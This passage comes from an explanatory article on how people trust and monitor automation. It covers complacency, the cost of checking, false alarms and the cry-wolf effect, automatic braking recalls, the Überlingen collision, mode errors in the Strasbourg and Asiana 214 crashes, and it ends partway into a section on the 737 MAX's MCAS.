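The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combines such findings in a model of how complacency develops. The model starts with the operator's tendency to rely on the machine. This tendency depends on the person, the machine and the situation. For example, a driver may rely on the car to read road signs because they like technology, the sign reader rarely makes mistakes and heavy traffic is keeping them busy.

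The tendency to rely on the machine then reduces attention. The driver looks at road signs less often, or looks at one while thinking about something else and takes little in. The driver becomes less aware of the situation, but nothing bad happens as long as the sign reader is right. This lack of consequences strengthens the tendency, so the driver checks even less on the next trip.

A driver who notices that the sign reader has failed will usually trust it less and start checking again. This second feedback counteracts the first, but only when someone notices a failure. A driver who passes the muddy sign at 80 and meets no workers, police or narrow lanes will remember the trip as another success for the sign reader. Unnoticed failures that cause no harm can therefore increase people's confidence in the machine.

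The model also helps explain why experience offers limited protection. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice with a reliable machine is mostly uneventful, and uneventful periods reduce checking. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. That may be reasonable for people who work with good equipment, but it means familiarity with automation doesn't necessarily make people suspicious of it.

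### Trust that fits the machine

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the act of depending on that person or machine. The two usually go together, but an operator may trust a machine and not have time to switch it on. A driver may also distrust a car's road-sign reader but follow it because a lorry is hiding the sign.

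Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

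A driver's trust in a machine can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a sign reader is correct 99 per cent of the time overall but often fails in low sun. A driver who trusts it equally at noon and at sunset trusts it too much at sunset. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust follows differences between a machine's functions, or changes in its performance from moment to moment, and "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. With poor resolution, a large drop in the machine's ability produces only a small drop in trust.

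People can base their trust on a machine's record, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowledge of what its designers intended it to do. The record is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a driver has seen a car's sign reader give 1,000 correct readings in a row. The chance of such a run is about 90 per cent if the reader is wrong once in 10,000 readings, and still about 37 per cent if it is wrong once in 1,000. The driver cannot reliably tell the two error rates apart from experience alone. Knowing that the camera is less reliable in mud and low sun would be more useful, because it tells the driver when to look at the real sign.

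People may be less likely to catch a failure when the system is more reliable. Suppose an early sign reader is wrong once in 100 readings and drivers catch half of its errors. In 10,000 readings, 50 errors get past them. A later version is wrong once in 10,000 readings, but drivers now check so rarely that they catch only one error in 20. On average, 0.95 errors get past them in 10,000 readings. The new version is far safer, although the chance that an error gets through has risen from 50 to 95 per cent. An engineer who assumed that drivers would still catch half of the errors would expect 0.5 to get through, underestimating the remaining risk by nearly half.

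Evidence is mixed on whether people miss a larger share of failures when automation is more reliable. Some experiments have found that they do, but the 1992 report found no such difference between software that caught 56 per cent of faults and software that caught 87.5 per cent. Parasuraman and his co-authors nevertheless suggested that complacency could limit people's performance after a total failure of automation that was 99 per cent reliable or better. Their experiment did not test reliability that high, which is more typical of automation in vehicles.

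### What a check is worth

A check pays, on average, only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the check itself costs. If *p* is the chance that a reading is wrong, *L* the loss from a missed error and *c* the cost of a check that always reveals an error, then checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a reading is wrong once in 10,000 times and a check takes 1 unit of effort. If a missed error does 1,000 units of harm, measured on the same scale, a check prevents an average of 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 unit of harm, so it is not worth the effort. If a missed error does 100,000 units of harm, a check prevents an average of 10 units and is worth the effort. The break-even point is 10,000 units of harm. If a check reveals only half of the errors, perhaps because the driver sometimes glances at the wrong sign, the break-even point doubles to 20,000 units.

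The calculation also shows why checking only some of the time can be sensible. If the sign reader is wrong once in 100 times at road works, a check there saves 10 units on average, even when a missed error does only 1,000 units of harm. A driver who accepts readings on a clear motorway but looks for the real sign at road works may be using attention well. Trust with high specificity would lead a driver to check in this way.

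The psychologist Neville Moray argued on similar grounds that researchers can call operators complacent only if they check less often than an optimal observer would. Even an optimal observer will miss some failures, because attention is limited and other tasks matter. When a missed error means a loss of 1,000 units in the example, the best policy is never to check, so an operator who follows it will miss every error. Before calling an operator who missed a failure complacent, researchers therefore need to know how often the operator looked, how likely failures were, and how large the losses were from checking and from missing a failure.

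By this standard, the 1993 result is harder to interpret than it first appears. Faults that the software missed disappeared after ten seconds, so to be sure of catching every one, participants had to check the gauges about 60 times in each ten-minute block. With the more reliable of the constant programs, those checks would catch only two failures. Participants told to concentrate on other tasks might reasonably check less often.

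Other results from the same experiment suggest that the constant group checked too little. People using software of varying reliability faced the same average number of failures but caught far more of them, with no measurable loss on the other tasks. People who had seven failures to catch in each block also did no better than those who had two, although they were about three and a half times as likely to find a failure when they looked at the gauges. If they had been weighing the benefits of checking against the drawbacks, they should have looked more often.

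In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modelled how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. When they compared earlier data with this standard, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. They concluded that complacency did not fit the data, because these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it worse. The participants may have improved because they were learning where to look.

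People using an automated aid can also fall short of the best possible performance for reasons other than complacency. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested people who had to decide whether a signal was present, with the help of aids that were 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable. The two more reliable aids improved their performance, but earlier studies had found that people with such aids perform well below what they could achieve by using the information optimally. Some of that shortfall may come from ignoring good advice.

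The best rate of checking also depends on whose effort and harm are counted. The driver makes the effort of every check, while a road worker may suffer much of the harm from a missed speed limit. The rate that suits the driver best could therefore be far too low for everyone's safety.

### Whether complacency explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, a common-sense idea that people mistake for a scientific explanation. One of their objections is that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. The explanation can then become circular, as when an investigator says that a crew missed a fault because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the fault.

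This is a sound objection to many explanations of accidents, but it applies less to the 1993 experiments. The researchers varied the software's reliability and measured detection separately, so they had evidence of a cause apart from the missed faults. They still inferred changes in participants' attention from how many failures the participants detected. Recording where people look would test that inference directly.

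Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that no evidence could show folk models to be wrong. In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust, three related concepts that they thought the critics had wrongly dismissed. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily responses and people's own reports, distinguish them from performance, and test claims about them.

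Their reply is convincing for trust, which researchers can measure separately from whether someone catches a failure. For complacency, the experiments provide a better answer. The 1993 team predicted that people would detect fewer failures when the software's reliability was constant, and the results could have contradicted them. Bagheri and Jamieson later reported data that they considered inconsistent with complacency, so evidence can count against the idea. The objection is still fair when an investigator uses "complacency" loosely enough to fit any missed warning.

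The third objection is that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover, and it is harder to answer. Volunteers in a laboratory dealt with failures every few minutes and risked nothing by missing them, while a train driver may work with a protection system for months without seeing it fail. The 2010 review found that experts are affected too, which makes the laboratory results more relevant to real work but does not justify calling a particular crew careless. The experiments measured missed failures, so any claim of self-satisfaction, which NASA's old definition included, needs separate evidence.

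*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* suggests settling the parallel dispute over situation awareness and workload with operational definitions, based largely on how researchers measure each concept. For complacency, researchers would specify a rate of checking for a given task and record whether the operator falls below it. This would meet much of Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism, since they wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and more on what people do. Researchers could still disagree about the right rate, which depends on the consequences of checking more or less often.

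Hollnagel and Dekker have since also criticized the field for treating variation in human performance as a fault. They argue that systems work largely because people adapt to conditions that designers did not foresee. Moving attention away from a steady machine can be a useful adaptation, as when a driver stops checking a speed display to watch a cyclist, but it can also be dangerous, as when the driver picks up a phone. An investigator would learn more from how long the driver looked away and what was on the road than from deciding whether the driver was complacent.

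## Warnings that people ignore or receive in conflict

Designers add alarms to call operators back from other tasks when something needs attention. Alarms sometimes fail to sound in time and sometimes sound when nothing is wrong, so operators still have to make checks that would mostly be unnecessary with a perfect alarm. People who have heard many false alarms may respond to the next one late or not at all.

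### How a threshold creates false alarms

Most quantities that a warning system measures, such as the gap to the car ahead, vary continuously, but the alarm is either on or off. The designer therefore has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds.

Suppose that software in a car combines the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed into a danger score. The score is imperfect because the same gap and speed can come before a crash or before the car ahead turns off the road. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 in safe cases and on 3 in dangerous ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the alarm sounds when the score exceeds 2, it sounds in 84 per cent of dangerous cases and 2.3 per cent of safe ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces misses from 16 to 2 per cent of dangerous cases, but raises false alarms to 16 per cent of safe cases, about seven times as many.

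In signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such choices, the distance between the two averages is called the sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). In this example it is 3, wherever the threshold is. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better sensor or better software. According to Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, the same trade-off applies to timing, because earlier collision warnings give drivers longer to react but are more often unnecessary. Designers of alerts for inattentive drivers face this trade-off too. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in almost all safety-related workplaces try to miss as few critical events as possible, so they usually set thresholds very low.

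### Why most alarms can be false

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it sounds. A driver who has just heard the alarm needs to know something else: how likely it is that this alarm is real. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. Bayes' formula combines them:

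PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous and that the alarm has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Then

PPV = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.00099 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.09

In an example with 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the alarm sounds in 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real, because safe cases are so much more common. Many studies use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which is 91 per cent here, rather than the share of safe cases in which the alarm sounds, which is 1 per cent.

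Raising the threshold would make a larger share of the alarms real, but the system would miss more dangers. If the scores follow bell curves as before, this system has a d′ of 4.65. A threshold high enough to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make nearly half of the alarms real, but the hit rate would drop to about 94 per cent, so the system would miss about six dangers in every 100 instead of one.

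Even an alarm that is usually false can be worth answering. By the same rule as for checks, a 9 per cent chance of danger justifies a response if the consequences of ignoring the danger would be more than about 11 times as bad as those of responding. Lifting a foot off the accelerator has very minor consequences, while shutting down an aircraft engine has serious ones. Drivers seem to make a similar distinction. In *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, a simulator study, more than two thirds of participants came off the accelerator after a false warning, but only about 6 per cent braked.

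### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is continuing with other tasks while it is silent. Lee and See used "reliance" more broadly. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested this distinction. It also found that people did not make the best use of warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid.

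A system's alarms and its silence can deserve very different levels of trust. In the worked example, 91 per cent of alarms are false, but silence is wrong only about once in 99,000 cases. A driver who judged the two separately would be sceptical of an alarm and relaxed when there was none. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, and this failure occurred in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. Some students had no aid, and others had a voice alert that was always right. Students with a false-alarm-prone aid heard alerts for all 40 failures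 and 32 false alarms. Those with a miss-prone aid heard alerts for only eight failures, with no false alarms, and had to find the other 32 failures themselves. The researchers told the students with error-prone aids which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | Response time, all trials | Response time after a real alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
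| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Miss-prone | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid answered its alerts as quickly as students with the perfect one. False alarms affected both responses. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to answer a real alert, and their joystick work suffered even in trials with no alert, when they could safely have left the gauge alone. They still believed the aid to some extent, agreeing with 93 per cent of the real alerts, apparently after double-checking the gauge, and with 35 per cent of the false ones.

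Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their experiment showed this, but half of its trials contained a failure, and a student whose aid missed one had at least 18 seconds to find it. A driver whose collision warning fails may have one second, and a miss can be fatal. The students with false alarms also heard 72 alerts, nine times as many as those with misses, and the researchers accept that the interruptions may have disturbed the joystick task. They also suggest that false alarms reduce trust in the whole system because people notice them at once but may never notice a miss. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, also argues that false alarms lower compliance by reducing trust.

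### Looking for the cry-wolf effect in real alerts

Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people respond slowly to real ones or ignore them. Wickens, who had worked on the laboratory experiment, also looked for the effect in air traffic control, where software warns controllers if two aircraft are on course to pass too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five US facilities to check whether each alert was real, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, and how long this took.

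Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false. But at facilities with a larger share of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss real ones or respond to them late, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

In the laboratory, 32 of the 72 alerts (44 per cent) from the false-alarm-prone aid were false, so the share of false alerts does not explain the different results. A more likely explanation is that the controllers were already following the aircraft on radar and often learned nothing new from the alert, while the students had to interrupt a demanding task to read a difficult gauge. False alarms may do the most harm to people who cannot easily check them.

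Five facilities is a small sample for this comparison, and some controllers work with far higher rates of unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so they may have counted some real alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 11 months of conflict alerts from West African upper airspace and classified 313 of 315 as false. Two real alerts are too few to show whether controllers there had stopped responding.

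Studies disagree on whether false alarms make car drivers ignore warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looked for hazards in moving road scenes with the help of sounds. They ignored the sounds when the system's errors included false alarms, whether its reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed a danger. Train drivers can acknowledge a warning in the cab by habit, so a response doesn't prove that they paid attention to it.

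### Cars and trucks that brake for no reason

Automatic emergency braking makes a false alarm more dangerous because the vehicle acts without waiting for the driver. In May 2026 Hyundai decided to recall 421,000 cars in the United States, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation*. Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months, according to The Brake Report, including four of crashes in which a closely following vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind. The remedy is camera software that times the braking differently, which amounts to a new threshold.

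The 376 reports amount to about one for every 1,100 recalled cars. This figure can't be used as a false alarm rate, because many owners never report an incident and it leaves out the times the system braked for a real danger. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) notes that complaints about Teslas slowing down for no reason rose after a 2021 recall for a similar problem. These slowdowns came from cruise control and other driver-assistance functions, not from emergency braking. Tesla changed the software in 2022, and Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed.

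NHTSA has collected 347 reports of false braking in Daimler trucks, 24 of which involved a crash or fire. It is also investigating Honda cars, and its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 106 complaints. According to Accardi, in *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes*, some owners complained that dealers had dismissed the incidents as normal operation. A system with a low threshold for braking can occasionally brake falsely when nothing is broken, but a driver who hears this from a dealer still has little idea when to expect it.

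Software faults can also cause false braking. In November 2026 the manufacturer Paccar was recalling more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software could lose its settings and revert to a default position too far to the left. The truck could then brake for a vehicle in the next lane. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports Paccar's estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the recalled trucks have the fault. The fault is a latent error in Reason's sense. A higher threshold would not correct it, because the system places the other vehicle in the wrong position.

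That month NHTSA also gave major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a stricter standard for automatic braking. The agency's head says in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* that existing systems prevent countless crashes, but that the technology has advanced less than expected and drivers need to be able to trust it.

### Überlingen: two instructions that contradicted each other

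On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The warning systems in both cockpits had worked, but an air traffic controller had told one crew to do the opposite of what its warning system indicated. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the events from the flight recorders.

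The two aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of ground equipment. TCAS first announces nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, and coordinates with the other aircraft so the two crews receive opposite instructions.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
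|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller, in Zurich, begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | The Tupolev pilot starts to descend. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing, whose pilot obeys. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb. The captain replies, "He is guiding us down." |
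| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction. He then places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, when it is to the left. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent by radio. The controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev, and the copilot speaks up again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both descending. |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both descended. Either source of instructions could have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. TCAS would have had the Tupolev climb while the Boeing descended. Under the controller's instructions alone, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, and BFU judges that this would also have prevented the collision.

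The Tupolev captain's choice was understandable given what he knew. The controller's urgent instruction had come before the one from TCAS and had mentioned the conflicting traffic, and the crew had already begun to descend. The BFU suggests that the captain may have expected a lot from air traffic control, doubted TCAS, or not known that TCAS would normally give the other crew the opposite instruction. It believes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The copilot who objected was sitting behind the pilots and had no official role on the flight.

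The crew's documents were inconsistent about whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised using TCAS in a simulator, because the simulators lacked the equipment.

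The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians' work on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screens, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know the alert was off, and nothing on the screens indicated it. BFU holds that a controller should keep aircraft apart with or without the alert, but adds that one who knew it was off might have worked more cautiously. A separate audible alert sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the conflict on his system two minutes before the collision, but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

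BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory whatever a controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gave the advisories similar priority, with exceptions such as avoiding the ground. Pilots are advised to check an engine-fire warning against other instruments, but the Tupolev crew had no better information to check the advisory against, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots, too fast to avoid each other by sight. An unnecessary climb also does little harm, while stopping to weigh the two instructions uses up the time left to act. BFU also recommended work on sending the advisories to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not depend on a radio call.

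In 2011, near Bern, another crew stopped following a TCAS advisory and switched to the controller's instructions, after the controller's clearance had put two aircraft on converging paths. The aircraft passed each other 0.6 nautical miles apart, with 50 feet of vertical separation, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) quoted on a pilots' forum.

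## Pilots who misread what the automation is doing

In other accidents, pilots misunderstood what their aircraft's automation was doing, unlike the Tupolev crew at Überlingen, who understood the instruction on their collision avoidance display but followed the controller instead. Some pilots gave the automation a command that, in its current state, had a different effect from the one they intended, and others relied on a function that had switched off.

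An airliner's autoflight system has three main parts. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight director shows the pilot what pitch and bank to fly. Each part can work in several modes. In each mode, the automation controls the aircraft, or guides the pilot, to meet a particular target, such as a height, heading, speed or rate of descent. The same knob can set different targets in different modes.

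Pilots change modes by pressing buttons or turning knobs, but modes also change by themselves. When an aircraft descends to the height the pilots selected, the autopilot levels off and holds that height. Pilots can also arm a mode, which means they select it but it starts only under certain conditions. Some mode changes are side effects of another action, such as moving the thrust levers by hand. The autopilot may also disconnect itself, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009 when the airspeed readings became unreliable.

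Short labels at the top of each pilot's main flight display show which modes are active, and a box usually appears around a new label for a few seconds. Pilots learn to confirm each selection by reading these labels, because pressing a button does not always change the mode.

### Mode errors and automation surprise

A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these errors using airline pilots' reports and simulated flights. They found that pilots had trouble mainly because they lost track of the active mode or did not fully understand how the modes worked together. These gaps often showed up only in unusual situations, when pilots had little time to work out what was happening.

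People usually make mode errors on simple devices by doing something, such as pressing a button on a remote control that is set to the wrong machine. Sarter and Woods pointed out that cockpit automation can change modes without a command, so pilots can also make mode errors by failing to act, much as Skitka's students made omission errors.

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) uses Sarter and Woods's work to explain the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India. Each pilot had a switch for his own flight director, but the automation's mode depended on both switches. During the approach, one pilot switched his flight director off and assumed that the other would do the same. With both off, the autothrottle would have held the aircraft's speed. But the second flight director stayed on, so selecting a lower altitude activated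 open descent, a mode in which the engines idle. This contributed to the aircraft hitting the ground short of the runway.

Pilots experience automation surprise when automation behaves unexpectedly. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro identifies two main causes, an inadequate mental model of the system and inadequate information about its current state. Better training may correct a poor mental model, but even a pilot who knows the system thoroughly has to find, read and interpret the right label at the right moment.

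A mode error may not surprise the pilots straight away. It is more dangerous when the aircraft seems to be doing roughly what they wanted, such as descending, because they have less reason to intervene than if it did something obviously strange.

### Strasbourg: two meanings of "33"

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon was descending through cloud towards Strasbourg when it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) followed a commission's investigation of almost two years but did not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast.

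The crew could control the descent in two modes, by setting either a vertical speed in feet per minute or a flight path angle, the slope of the descent in degrees. One button switched between the modes, and both used the same knob and display window. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "33". The letters that identified the mode were about a third the size of the numbers.

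The captain had worked out before the approach that he needed an angle of 3.3 degrees. Ignoring wind, the vertical speed for a given angle is

vertical speed = forward speed × tan(angle)

One knot is about 101.3 feet a minute, so at a typical approach speed of 145 knots this gives

145 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet a minute

The commission used a similar figure of about 800 feet a minute, and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute is about four times that rate. But the aircraft was flying at 180 to 190 knots, and at that speed the same angle gives 1,050 to 1,110 feet a minute, so it was descending about three times as fast as it should have been.

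The flight recorders established that the descent began at the correct distance from the airport, that the autopilot was on, and that the vertical speed settled at 3,300 feet a minute. From other recorded data, the commission concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. However, the recorders did not capture what the panel displayed or which buttons the captain pressed, so the commission had to infer how this had happened. It considered three explanations:

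- The crew believed that they had selected the angle mode. The captain may have forgotten to switch modes, or pressed an identical button nearby that displayed altitude in metres. The commission judged this "quite probable".
- The captain knew that he was in vertical speed mode but entered the digits he remembered from his briefing. The commission also judged this "quite probable".
- The mode button failed, or a fault changed the selected value before it reached the autopilot. The commission thought this very unlikely.

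Only the first explanation is strictly a mode error. A captain who entered the remembered digits would have known the mode but used a number meant for a different one.

The commission also estimated, from incident reports, that crews confused the modes and failed to notice for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. It put faults that changed the selected value at about once in a million hours. On those figures, confusion was about ten times as likely as a corrupted value before considering anything specific to this flight. Both estimates are rough, and the second rests on a single faulty unit. The digits also count against a corrupted value, which would have come out at 3,300 only by coincidence. However, a faulty mode button would explain the digits just as well as the captain forgetting to press it.

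The crew had about a minute to notice the fast descent, whatever caused it. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, the end of its scale. The display indicated faster descents only with a number and a change of colour to amber, which it should have shown for about the last 40 seconds. The main flight display showed the crew's selected speed, heading and altitude, but not the target they had selected for the descent.

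With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, but did not question why it was speeding up. Both pilots were concentrating on their position left or right of the approach path, because the controller's directions had not lined them up with it. They did not make the required height check nine nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon, where they were about 550 feet too low. The aircraft had no system to warn of nearby ground. The captain had flown A320s for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

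The Commission of Investigation criticised the crew for communicating little and failing to check each other's work or the automation's. It also found that the displays suited normal flight but did not adequately alert a crew who had made a wrong entry. It could not show that the panel's layout had caused the crew's error, but its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) call for an unambiguous display of the selected value. This is reasonable, because "33" and "3.3" are easy to confuse whether or not this captain confused them. The commission added that many of its criticisms applied to other modern airliners, which also showed modes in small letters that pilots had to look at directly and decode.

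### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, describes how the pilots switched off automatic speed control without realising it.

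The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel, which was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. The pilot, the instructor beside him and a third pilot observing in the cockpit all missed the change.

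Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the case, explains that HOLD was designed this way because pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change engine power temporarily. With HOLD, they can move the levers, and the autothrottle does not change the setting. This is convenient as long as the pilot knows that the autothrottle is no longer controlling speed.

The crew almost restored speed control by accident. According to the NTSB's presentation on the crash, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode if the autopilot and both flight directors had been off at the same time. The pilots turned each flight director off at some point, but never had both off together, and they left the instructor's on. Some pilots informally switched both off and on again, but Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this practice. As at Bangalore 23 years earlier, leaving one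 flight director on kept the autothrottle out of the mode that would have held the speed.

At 500 feet, a pilot who glanced at the airspeed would have seen 137 knots, which was correct for landing. But the speed was falling quickly and the engines were idling. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when it needed about 700. By 90 feet, its speed had dropped to 110 knots. The instructor called out "speed" and added power, but it was too late to climb away.

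Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed. According to GBH (2014), the airline argued that the pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. The NTSB's four probable causes all concerned the crew: they managed the descent badly, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and waited too long to abandon the landing. The NTSB said that the complexity of the automation, and inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, had contributed by making a mode error more likely. It also listed fatigue and poor supervision by the instructor among the contributing factors.

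The NTSB had good reason to emphasise the crew's monitoring, because the pilots could have seen the airspeed falling on their displays without understanding HOLD. Asiana's argument helps explain why they did not look. The NTSB itself attributed the poor monitoring partly to the crew's expectations and reliance on automation. Christopher Hart, its acting chairman, said in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) that the crew had relied too much on automated systems without fully understanding how those systems interacted.

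Pilots who read the automation's label may still misunderstand what it is doing. A Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, caused the autothrottle to reduce power. According to *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014), the autothrottle used the same label for two behaviours. The crew expected one, but the other was in effect. They knew that the altimeter on the captain's side had failed, but not how its false readings would affect the autothrottle.

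### The 737 MAX: a function without a label

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An automated function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots had no mode label showing that it was active. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that neither the crew's manuals nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

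Boeing added MCAS to change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS could respond to a high reading by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to lower the nose. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

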